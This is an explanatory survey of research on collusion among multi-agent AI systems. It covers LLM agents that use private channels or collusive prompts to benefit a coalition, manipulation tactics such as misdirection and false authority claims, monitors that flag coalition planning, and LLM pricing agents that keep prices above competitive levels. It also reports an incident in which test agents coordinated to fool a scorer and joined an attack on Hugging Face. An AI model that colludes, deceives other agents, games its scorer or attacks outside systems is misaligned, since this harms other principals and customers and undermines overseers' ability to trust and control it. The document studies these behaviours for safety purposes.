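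The result also depends on how the researcher divides the credit. If A and C received all the points for the pairs they form with B, B would earn nothing at (1, 2, 1) and could earn 5 by moving to slot 1. For a coalition of A and C, coalition advantage would then be 5 instead of 0. The team's total is the same under both rules, so the researcher can't use the joint objective to decide which is right. An audit for this kind of collusion needs individual payoffs, even though the cooperative problem itself does not.

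Nakamura and colleagues also use a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate the evidence of collusion in the agents' messages from 0 to 5. They average its ratings across three prompts. In the simplest prompt, they ask whether collusion occurred. In the other two, they ask about attempts to influence or manipulate agents on other channels.

To check the judge, three people rated the same 36 transcripts. The judge's ranking correlated with the median human rating at 0.67 for the simplest prompt and about 0.4 for the other two. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did. But 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the judge and a person. For one of the harder prompts, the judge's average correlation with the other raters was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a person.

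### A private channel between two agents

The experiments use the hospital and meeting tasks described earlier and a third environment, in which agents representing software engineers divide up a list of tickets. Each agent can claim at most one ticket. The team earns points for each claim, with more for urgent work, and loses points for duplicate claims. It also loses points for doing the work, and the amount depends on each engineer's skills and free hours. Only that engineer's agent knows these, so the agents have to talk to find a good allocation.

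To test for collusion, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents the private channel described earlier. They presented it the same way as the public one and didn't suggest colluding. In the control runs, all agents shared a single public channel.

A further condition tested whether the pair could collude when asked. The researchers told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximise its joint reward. They ran 19 models in every condition. The table counts the models whose scores rose compared with the control runs:

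| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and collusive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row counts any increase in coalition advantage, however small. If the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall. If the models were independent, there would then be about a 32% chance of 11 or more of the 19 showing an increase. The chance of 15 or more doing so would be only about 1%, so the effect of the collusive prompt is much harder to explain by luck. These percentages are approximate because the models faced the same seeds and some come from the same developer, so they aren't fully independent.

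Nakamura and colleagues report a more sensitive test in an appendix, using the size of each change as well as its direction. Without a collusive prompt, the results across all 19 models were:

| Measure | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The rise in the judge score is statistically significant, but the rise in coalition advantage isn't. According to the appendix, a private channel reliably produces collusive communication but not a reliable gain from the coalition's actions. This is more cautious than the abstract's claim that most models "exhibit a propensity to collude" when given the channel. The experiment doesn't rule out a real gain, because the interval for coalition advantage is wide enough to include one.

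Part of the rise in the judge score may reflect the set-up rather than what the agents wrote. The simplest prompt lists secrecy among the signs of strong collusion, and the researchers created the secrecy here, so the judge may have given higher scores if it could tell that the channel was private. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Other leading models gave broadly similar results, but a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower scores and found less collusion in the unprompted conversations.

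GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain in coalition advantage when Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of seeds from 10 to 50. The average rise was 2.18, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model for further testing because its advantage had risen a lot in the main comparison. That choice makes a false positive more likely, and if the 50 seeds include the original 10, the estimate is probably too high. The researchers call the result exploratory and didn't repeat the test on other models because of the cost.

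### When messages and actions disagree

Models whose messages became more collusive did not reliably gain more for their coalitions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in judge score and the change in coalition advantage was −0.24 without a collusive prompt and −0.14 with one, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Nakamura and colleagues use "collusion on paper" to describe agents that plan to collude in their messages but often don't carry out the plan.

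Some of these messages may also be ordinary teamwork. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose judge score didn't change, wrote short statements about which ticket it would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose, wrote at length and was more ready to coordinate.

In a published excerpt, two Claude agents compare their costs. Reviewing a ticket would cost the first agent 1.12 and the second 1.75, while testing it would cost them 1.57 and 2.45. The second agent suggests that the first do the review, since the first agent's cost for that is lower, and says it could do the testing. The suggestion is helpful but slightly mistaken, because that division would cost 3.57 in total and the reverse would cost 3.32.

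Agents explicitly told to collude sometimes failed because they lacked the skill. In one test, researchers let colluding Kimi-K2 agents choose first, but the agents passed over better tickets and their results hardly improved. Kimi-K2 agents also gained a larger coalition advantage when simply told to maximise the coalition's reward than when their prompts encouraged deception.

Nakamura and colleagues then gave coalitions specific ways to persuade the others. In "helpful misdirection", a colluder presents a poor choice as good for the listener. In an "authority nudge", it claims to be an organiser whose advice takes priority. In a "reciprocity trade", it describes its own preferred outcome as a favour to someone else. The researchers tried each tactic on the ticket task with three models and three communication networks, for nine combinations. These are the averages of the published results,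 where a lower regret is better for the coalition:

| Tactic | Average coalition regret | Combinations in which regret fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.09 | – |
| Helpful misdirection | 4.58 | 5 of 9 |
| Authority nudge | 4.84 | 5 of 9 |
| Reciprocity trade | 5.71 | 3 of 9 |

Coalition regret fell in only 13 of the 27 comparisons, though Nakamura and colleagues describe the effect as a significant reduction. They also point out that at least one of the three tactics helped in eight of the nine combinations, but that is about what chance would produce. If each tactic had an even chance of helping, at least one would help seven times out of eight. Misdirection seems safer for the coalition than the other two tactics. It never raised regret by more than about 40%, while the others more than doubled it in the worst cases, when the colluders converged on the same ticket.

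False beliefs can spread without lowering the joint score much. In the meeting task, several adversarial agents repeated the same lie, for example that a particular colleague was away all week. Belief in the lie rose roughly in line with the number of adversaries, but the joint score changed less. When each adversary lied about a different colleague, the lies spread less and lowered the score more. Agents in well-connected networks could often check a claim with a neighbour and reject it.

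Agents accepted the lie in 8 of 40 cases, but in none once every agent had a reliable record of the colleague's availability. The adversaries still sent about as many false messages, so the improvement came from agents checking the claims.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported any coalition planning on the public one. With GPT-5.4-mini agents that had a collusive prompt, the monitor reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 seeds, a statistically significant change. But its instructions require it to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, even a harmless one, such as two honest agents agreeing not to claim the same ticket. A test on pairs of agents with no collusive prompt would show how often the monitor interrupts useful planning.

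### Covert coalitions in the hospital

The hospital task has two kinds of agent. Departments such as surgery and radiology schedule their own patients, while a single resource provisioner controls a stockpile and moves supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of departments alone, and gave them one of three instructions:

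- Covert coalitions should increase their own reward while keeping the team's total the same, which the paper describes as λ ≈ 0.5.
- Self-promotional saboteurs should increase their own reward without protecting the total, described as λ = 1.
- Self-sacrificing saboteurs should lower the total even at their own expense, also described as λ = 1.

The agents received these aims as written prompts, so the values of λ are labels for the prompts. The researchers couldn't set the weight inside a model. Normalised regret for the whole team was:

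| Instruction | Coalition with the provisioner | Departments alone |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 0.04–0.09 | Near the baseline |
| Self-promotional | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Self-sacrificing | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

The range of 0.04–0.09 matches the results of teams without a hidden aim, so a researcher who looked only at the joint score would have no reason to suspect a covert coalition. Coalitions with the provisioner also had low regret themselves (0.02–0.08) and usually a positive coalition advantage. Covert coalitions of departments kept the total near the baseline too, but their own regret was higher (0.20–0.32).

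The scoring rules make it possible to shift penalties between departments without changing the team's total. The 300-point penalty for missing supplies comes out of the credited reward of the department that runs short. Suppose two departments each need a unit of anaesthetic and only one unit is available. The team loses 300 points whichever department goes without, but a provisioner colluding with one department can make sure the other takes the penalty. Departments are less able to shift penalties this way because they mostly control their own schedules.

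Nakamura and colleagues attribute the success of coalitions with a provisioner to that agent's control over shared resources and bottlenecks, and recommend watching powerful agents more closely. The pattern is plausible, but each condition had only five seeds. A total near the baseline could also mean that a coalition did very little. In the self-promotional condition, for example, the basic prompt told agents to increase overall damage as well as their own reward, yet coalitions with a provisioner left the total at its usual level.

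The covert condition also exposes a gap in the definition of Δ-collusion. A coalition that follows its instructions perfectly doesn't lower the joint objective, so it isn't Δ-collusive for any Δ above zero. The researchers therefore apply the same idea, a change from the control, to coalition advantage and judge scores in the main comparison of 19 models.

A very small Δ wouldn't solve this problem. The shift to (1, 2, 1) in the scheduling example lowers the team's score by 1 point out of 17, a normalised regret of about 0.06. Language-model teams often lose more than that through ordinary mistakes, as the GPT-4.1-mini teams did in Terrarium's meeting task. A threshold low enough to flag the coalition would also flag many honest teams.

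### Finding a coalition nobody planted

Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition. That holds in their experiments because they chose the pair, but an auditor of a real system would have to search for it. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs. If the auditor ran an independent test on each pair, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. In practice the tests would overlap, so the true figure would differ, but the auditor would still need a stricter standard than for a single known pair.

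The private channel gives the pair extra messages as well as secrecy, so two loyal agents might use it to compare their costs and choose better tickets. Their own regret would fall and coalition advantage would rise, even though both were pursuing only the team's goal. The audit infers collusion from the agents' actions and can't establish their motives.

In most of the experiments, all the agents on a team ran on the same model, so mixed teams might behave differently. With only one round of choices, coalition members can't build trust or repay favours later, and the other agents can't notice a pattern of bad deals and stop cooperating.

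In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated on an aim that nobody had given them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. It also found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

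The investigators worked out what had happened from records of the agents' activity, not from a joint score. METR reconstructed the coordination from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but the extent of the security breach was outside the scope of its investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. The company traced this access using security monitoring and a log of more than 17,000 events.

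## Measuring harm when agents' interests differ

In the scheduling example, A and C's move to slot 1 counts as collusion because it lowers the team's total from 17 points to 16. This assumes that all three agents are supposed to maximise the total. If they work for three different people, and each agent wants only its own credited reward, the game is mixed-motive and there is no special reason to judge outcomes by the total. Harm can still be measured in some mixed-motive games. Some attacks leave every agent worse off or no better off, and in some simulated markets researchers can calculate exactly how close the firms are to full collusion.

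### Why there is no agreed optimum

These are the credited rewards for all eight assignments, using the same rule as before (each pair splits its 6 points, and each agent keeps its own points for slot 1):

| Assignment (A, B, C) | A | B | C | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 48 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 150 |
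| (1, 2, 2) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 48 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 11 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 99 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No agent can gain by moving alone from (2, 1, 2) or (1, 2, 1), so both are Nash equilibria. They are also the only Pareto-optimal assignments, because each of the other six is worse than one of these two for at least one agent and better for none. B prefers the first, while A and C prefer the second.

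The last three columns are welfare functions. (2, 1, 2) has the higher sum, which is the utilitarian standard. (1, 2, 1) has the higher minimum, which is the egalitarian standard, and the higher product, which is a standard named after the mathematician John Nash. The Nash standard here assumes that each agent gets zero if they fail to agree. A and C's shift therefore lowers welfare by 1 point by the utilitarian standard but raises it by the other two.

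*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists these three standards and a fourth, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which compares each agent's gain with the most it could get. A and C could get at most 5 points each, and B at most 11. At (2, 1, 2) they get 60%, 100% and 60% of these maximums, and at (1, 2, 1) they get 100%, 55% and 100%. The shares are slightly more equal at (2, 1, 2), so the fourth standard favours that equilibrium, and the four standards are split evenly between the two.

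Some rankings also depend on the units. Suppose A and C record their rewards on a scale that doubles the numbers. The sum is then 23 at (2, 1, 2) and 26 at (1, 2, 1), so the utilitarian ranking reverses, although nobody's preferences have changed. The minimum becomes 6 at both. The products quadruple, so their order stays the same. But the product ranking depends on what each agent would get without an agreement. If B could earn 5 points alone and the others nothing, the product of the gains from agreement, in the original units, would be 54 at (2, 1, 2) and 25 at (1, 2, 1), which reverses the ranking.

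A welfare function can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe two equilibria with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). If the players swapped places in the second, the payoffs would be (11, 1), and both players do better than that at (15, 10). No standard that treats the players alike and ranks an outcome higher when everyone gains could favour (1, 11). The same test can't rank the outcomes in the scheduling example, because (3, 11, 3) has the highest single payoff and (5, 6, 5) has higher payoffs for the two worst-off agents.

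*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies "no-conflict games", which are general-sum games in which all the agents have the same most preferred outcomes even if their payoffs differ. A researcher can use one of those outcomes as the reference for measuring harm without choosing a welfare function.

### Disagreement about fairness can itself cause harm

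Suppose B's developer trains it to maximise the sum, while A's and C's developers train theirs to maximise the minimum. B takes slot 1 because it expects (2, 1, 2), and A and C take slot 1 because they expect (1, 2, 1). The result, (1, 1, 1), is worse for all three than either equilibrium. If the developers had chosen the opposite standards, all three would have taken slot 2 and earned nothing.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can arise without a selfish agent or an attacker. They illustrate it with two people who want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Bach has the higher sum and Stravinsky the higher minimum. If they toss a coin to choose the concert, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which gives the highest product.

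To test the effect, the researchers trained agents in four simple games. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, had a single obvious form of cooperation. The other two were bargaining problems, a repeated version of the concert game and a coin game with unequal rewards. They then paired agents that had trained separately. The pairs usually cooperated in the first two games. In the bargaining games, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse. In the unequal coin game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

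The researchers also had to score these results without assuming that one standard was correct. For each welfare function in the experiment, they divided the pair's gain over the no-agreement outcome by the largest possible gain, then kept the highest fraction. If we apply this to the scheduling example with the sum and the minimum as welfare functions, (1, 1, 1) scores 9/17 (0.53) on the sum and 2/5 (0.40) on the minimum, so its final score is 0.53. Both equilibria score 1. The method detects a failure to agree, but a coalition that forces its favourite equilibrium on everyone else also scores 1.

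In a further test, agents could switch between several welfare functions, and coordination failed only when the two agents had none in common. But the flexible agents were easier to exploit, because a partner that insisted on one welfare function could get them to accept it. In all these experiments the agents knew each other's rewards, which independently developed systems often would not.

### Attacks that benefit none of the agents

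The attacks described earlier, which move agents out of (2, 1, 2), change the three credited rewards as follows:

| Agents the attacker misleads | Result | Change for A | Change for B | Change for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 2) | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| C | (2, 1, 1) | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| A and C | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| B | (2, 2, 2) | −3 | −11 | −3 |

No agent gains in any row, so a researcher can call all four results harmful without choosing between the sum, the minimum and the product. The same is true if the agents start from (1, 2, 1) and an attacker misleads the same agents. The researcher needs each agent's payoff with and without the attack, but not a joint objective.

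Measuring harm requires a welfare function when an attack helps some agents and hurts others. If an attacker misleads both A and B at (2, 1, 2), the result is (1, 2, 2). A gains 2 points, B loses 8 and C loses 3, so the total falls by 9. Someone who cared only about A would still consider the attack a success.

Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict suggests another measure, the distance from the Pareto frontier. Using it requires knowing every outcome the agents could have reached. A researcher can tell that (1, 1, 1) is below the frontier without comparing one agent's gains with another's, but the distance depends on the direction of measurement. A move to (2, 1, 2) would add 1, 6 and 1 points for the three agents, respectively, while a move to (1, 2, 1) would add 3, 1 and 3.

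Distance from the Pareto frontier measures waste but not exploitation. It is zero at the outcome A and C prefer, and also when one player defects while the other cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Selfish choices and individual mistakes

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose because its members act selfishly. It compares the best attainable welfare with the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, usually as a ratio. If agents in the scheduling example must make fixed choices, the ratio is 17/16, or about 1.06. If they can choose randomly, there is also an equilibrium in which B takes slot 1 with probability 5/6, and A and C each do so with probability 11/12. No agent can gain by changing its own probability. The average total welfare is then 10.5, which raises the price of anarchy to about 1.62.

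This ratio depends on the game and not on what the agents actually do, so it can't measure the damage a particular attack caused. It can still help diagnose a low total, because an average below 10.5 over many runs can't be explained solely by competent selfish agents playing an equilibrium. Computing the ratio requires a welfare function and the worst equilibrium, which may be hard to find in a large game.

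Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is the credit it could gain by changing only its own action. This doesn't require a welfare function. If an attacker misleads A at (2, 1, 2), A's regret is 1, while B's and C's are zero. Regret correctly identifies A as the agent that chose badly, even though B loses more. It is much less useful for judging the overall result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's regret is zero at mutual defection and 2 at mutual cooperation, so using regret as a harm score would rate mutual defection as harmless, even though both players do worse there.

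*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) combines these ideas in a model where several principals each delegate to one agent. In its example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6 points, or a beach road, worth 2. Congestion takes 3 points from each car if both choose the motorway, and 2 if both choose the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, an average of 4.

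A passenger could also get a bad result because the car wants the wrong thing or drives badly. Sourbut and colleagues therefore separate four possible sources of trouble:

| | One agent and its principal | The agents as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other |
| Capability | How close the agent comes to its best response | How much of the loss from selfish play the group avoids |

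In the car example, the only equilibrium has an average payoff of 3, and the best possible average is 4. If two competent cars averaged 3.5, for instance by sometimes taking turns, they would have a collective capability of 0.5. Sourbut and colleagues use their measures to bound the principals' welfare regret, which is the highest average payoff the principals could get minus the average they actually get. The bound adds up losses from misaligned agents, individual mistakes and poor cooperation, plus a term for differences in how the principals' and agents' payoffs are scaled.

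This last term matters even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose A's and C's agents use numbers twice as large as their principals do. Each agent still has exactly its principal's preferences, so its individual alignment is perfect. But the agents' combined total is highest at (1, 2, 1), as calculated earlier, while the principals' total is highest at (2, 1, 2). Perfectly cooperative agents would choose (1, 2, 1) and leave the principals 1 point short. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and capability guarantee only a Pareto-optimal outcome for the principals. To reach the principals' highest total, the agents must also give each principal the right weight.

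In simulations with small, randomly generated games, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Estimating the measures from data was harder. Judging an agent's capability requires comparing its result with better and worse alternatives, but if the agents always behave the same way, the data don't include those alternatives. Sourbut and colleagues' estimates of capability therefore require observations of the agents acting both alone and together. These estimates were less accurate than the estimates of alignment.

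### Collusion against a named victim

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a general definition for partially observable stochastic games, the many-step games with private information described earlier. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* restates and applies it. The definition compares the agents' joint policy π′ with a baseline policy π. If Uᵏ is agent k's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, then π′ is weakly collusive when:

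- there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no agent is both
- Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j
- Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i.

Strong collusion also requires both policies to be Nash equilibria.

The shift from (2, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1) meets all these conditions. A and C each gain 2 points, B loses 5, and both assignments are equilibria, so this is strong collusion. The definition doesn't use the total, so the result would be the same if the shift had raised the total. The definition also detects the shift that coalition advantage missed.

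But whether a choice counts as collusion depends on the baseline. If the agents normally settled on (1, 2, 1), A and C's choice of slot 1 would change nothing and wouldn't count. If the agents then moved to (2, 1, 2), B would gain 5 points at the expense of the other two. That wouldn't count either, because at least two agents must gain for it to be collusion.

*Voluntary Collusion* applies the weak definition to a four-player bluffing card game. Each player lays down cards and claims they match a target, and only the next player can challenge the claim. A successful challenge earns the challenger points and puts the bluffer at risk of elimination. The researchers gave two players a secret channel, which they could use to agree to let each other's bluffs pass. These two players challenged 30.7% of the time instead of 97.6%. Their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the average for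 the other two fell from 3.89 to 3.06.

The colluders gained far more than their victims lost, so adding up all four scores would have shown an improvement. The two pairs also had different baseline scores, so the useful comparison is between each pair's score and its own baseline. The researchers didn't test for strong collusion, because language models need not play equilibrium strategies and checking whether they did would have required a separate analysis.

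The definition doesn't depend on secrecy or intentions, which makes it easier to test but also very broad. If two bakeries share a delivery van, both may earn more while a third loses customers. This would be weak collusion, though many people would call it fair competition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes a narrower definition as the usual one, in which several actors must deviate together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. This would exclude the bakeries, but it requires someone to write the rules first. If nobody had told A and C to maximise the total, it isn't clear what rule they broke.

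An auditor who can't observe payoffs may find very little evidence of collusion in the agents' messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested one environment in which agents colluded without being instructed to. The agents explicitly mentioned the coordination in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes. Their model of collusion has no rewards. It labels each action as either collusive or socially beneficial, so whoever applies the labels must already know which actions are which.

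### Pricing as a source of ground truth

Research on pricing shows that a joint objective isn't the only source of ground truth. Suppose two firms sell similar products and each wants as much profit as possible. If the researcher knows how demand depends on prices, two benchmarks follow from the game itself. One is the profit at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which economists treat as the competitive result. The other is the profit the two firms would earn if a single monopolist set both prices. The researcher can place the observed profit between them:

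collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a market from an earlier study by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). The pricing agents in that study used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. They could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. Their strategies resembled a system of rewards and punishments, in which a firm responded to the other's price cut by cutting its own price and then gradually raising it again. But critics doubted that firms would use these agents, because the agents needed a long and costly training period and competitors could easily exploit them.

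In this market, each unit costs 1 to produce. With two firms and Fish and colleagues' scale for quantities, firm i sells:

qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The benchmarks are a competitive price of about 1.47, which earns each firm 22.3, and a monopoly price of about 1.92, which earns each firm 33.7. If one firm charges the monopoly price and the other charges 1.66, the first earns about 20 and the second about 41. In a single round, each firm is therefore tempted to undercut the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

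If both firms charge 1.70, each earns 30.4, and the collusion index is (30.4 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or 0.71. The same formula with prices instead of profits would give about 0.5, so researchers need to state which version they use.

The index also measures the firms' gain, not the customers' loss. By the standard formula for consumer surplus in this demand model, customers lose 38.8 when prices rise from the competitive to the monopoly level, while the two firms together gain 22.9. The index can also mislead because profits fall if the firms raise prices too far, so a low and a high price can give the same value. Each firm earns 30.4 at a price of either 1.70 or 2.14, so the index is 0.71 at both, but customers lose 20.7 at the lower price and 52.5 at the higher one.

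Moving from competitive to monopoly prices is a Pareto improvement if only the firms are counted. The harm falls on customers, who aren't agents in the game. So a researcher who uses competition as the zero point is judging whose interests matter, as is one who chooses a joint objective. After that choice, the score can be calculated from the prices and the demand function alone, without anyone interpreting a transcript.

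### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning agents with language models. In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell it the demand function, suggest cooperation or reveal that its competitor was a computer. The agents couldn't exchange messages. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself.

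The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. The first set repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. The second set included the point that a lower price than the competitor's usually brings more sales. Under both sets, prices and profits in the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level. Prices and profits were significantly higher under the first set, with profits close to the monopoly level. Some of these prices were above the monopoly price, and in that range the index understates the harm to customers.

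The original experiment used a model from 2023, but Fish and colleagues report in their 2026 revision that the findings also held for GPT-5.2. The findings held when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, when demand was noisy or unequal, and in a separate auction experiment.

Agents might keep prices above the competitive level because they fear retaliation or because they fail to discover that a lower price would earn more, and the prices alone don't show which. Fish and colleagues tested the first explanation by rewinding runs to an early round and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that worry about a price war can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much that worry contributed to the high prices in the original runs. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents'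 own plans mentioned a price war.

Other work has found similar behaviour in different markets. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) studies a repeated game between a trader who quotes prices and one who accepts them. When both use simple learning algorithms to increase their own wealth, they converge on strategies that raise prices above the competitive level. Firms can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) tests ways of governing collusion between language models. It builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by such models came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

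A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues that these results expose a gap in safety testing, because each agent may faithfully pursue its assigned goal while the group produces a result that nobody intended. An audit of one pricing agent could find that it follows its instructions but miss that two such agents together overcharge customers. The collusion index measures the joint result, so it can detect the overcharging even if both agents pass individual tests.

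It is less certain how far the experiments apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for often relying on long learning periods, identical firms and competitors willing to adopt collusive strategies. It instead studies agents that start with different trained strategies, including competitive and collusive ones, and must decide how to adapt during the game. Fish and colleagues' experiments avoid the long training period and include some unequal firms, but in every run both firms leave pricing to an algorithm.

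Outside a simulation, an auditor also has to estimate costs and demand, and small errors in the benchmarks can change the index considerably. If the auditor in the example above estimated competitive profit at 25 instead of 22.3, the index would fall from 0.71 to 0.62, even though the firms behaved the same way.

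## What cooperative settings leave out

Researchers could avoid welfare functions and market benchmarks by studying only teams with a joint objective. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Many deployed agents will serve principals with different interests.
2. Some serious failures can occur only when interests differ.
3. Results from teams don't reliably carry over to agents whose interests differ.

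If all three are true, researchers who study only teams will miss failures that matter in practice and won't be able to predict them from their team results. That would be a reason to study mixed-motive settings as well as teams.

### Who deployed agents work for

Most language-model agents that work together today seem to have a single owner. Hammond and colleagues write that existing multi-agent systems are rare and often highly controlled, as in automated warehouses. The roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI also belonged to one company.

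But software with different owners already interacts in simpler ways. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use algorithms that set prices based on data such as the weather and competitors' prices. According to research that Hammond and colleagues describe, the algorithms raised profit margins by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web crawlers, programs that download pages to train language models. Competing crawlers sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. The crawlers worked for different owners and didn't communicate with each other, but they used the same websites, and much of the harm fell on other people.

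There is less evidence about agents that bargain on behalf of different people. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, says interactions are shifting from predominantly cooperative to mixed-motive as companies deploy more agents, but gives no figures. The shift is plausible, partly because one owner's agents will have to deal with other owners' agents. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agents, which all seek a low price, might negotiate with a supplier's sales agents, which all seek a high one. A survey could correctly count these as two cooperative teams and still miss the conflict between them.

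The first premise is therefore already true of pricing software and shared online services. For agents that negotiate, it is still mainly a forecast.

### Failures that need different interests

Free-riding is the simplest failure of this kind. In one game that Willis and colleagues use, each of four agents has one unit to keep or contribute to a common fund. The fund doubles all contributions and divides the result equally, so an agent that contributes its unit gets back only half a unit from its own contribution.

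| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent always gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit than by contributing it, so four selfish agents all keep theirs and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if they all contributed. If every agent's payoff were the group's total, each would contribute, because the group gives up one unit with each contribution and gets two back.

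An agent can be idle without free-riding. The PPO assistant in the Minecraft experiments shared the human's reward and was idle only because it had learned badly. Better training can fix that problem, but a free-rider has already learned what its actions do.

Bargaining can break down when agents have private information. Suppose a seller's agent offers an item worth 50 to the seller. The buyer's agent values it at either 60 or 100, with equal probability, and only the buyer's agent knows which. If the seller's agent asks for 60, it always sells and gains 10. If it asks for 100, it sells half the time and gains 25 on average. So it asks for 100, and when the buyer's agent values the item at 60, the two miss a deal that would have benefited both.

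The buyer can't solve this by saying the item is worth only 60 to it, because a buyer who valued it at 100 would say the same. If each agent's payoff were the pair's combined gain, the price wouldn't matter, and the buyer could tell the truth. Hammond and colleagues point out that such breakdowns result from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

Threats also depend on agents having separate payoffs. Suppose one agent can knock a rival's booking system offline, which would lower the rival's payoff by 10 points and the attacker's by 1, and it demands 4 points not to do so. If the rival believes the threat, it does better to hand over the 4 points. But if both agents cared only about their combined payoff, the transfer would leave that total unchanged and the attack would lower it by 11, so the first agent would have no reason to make the demand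 or carry out the attack.

Even between selfish agents, the threat is weak, because carrying it out after the rival refuses costs the attacker 1 and gains it nothing. The attacker would benefit from a way to bind itself in advance. Honest traders have the same problem with promises. If a seller must deliver data worth 5 to the buyer before the buyer pays the agreed price of 3, the buyer does better by keeping the money. A seller who expects this won't deliver, even if producing the data costs only 2 and both would gain from the trade. Agents whose shared payoff is the combined gain of 3 don't need the promise, because the payment doesn't change that payoff.

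Better tools for making binding commitments would help the attacker as well as the honest traders. Hammond and colleagues note that agents could also use commitments defensively, for example by binding themselves never to give in to threats.

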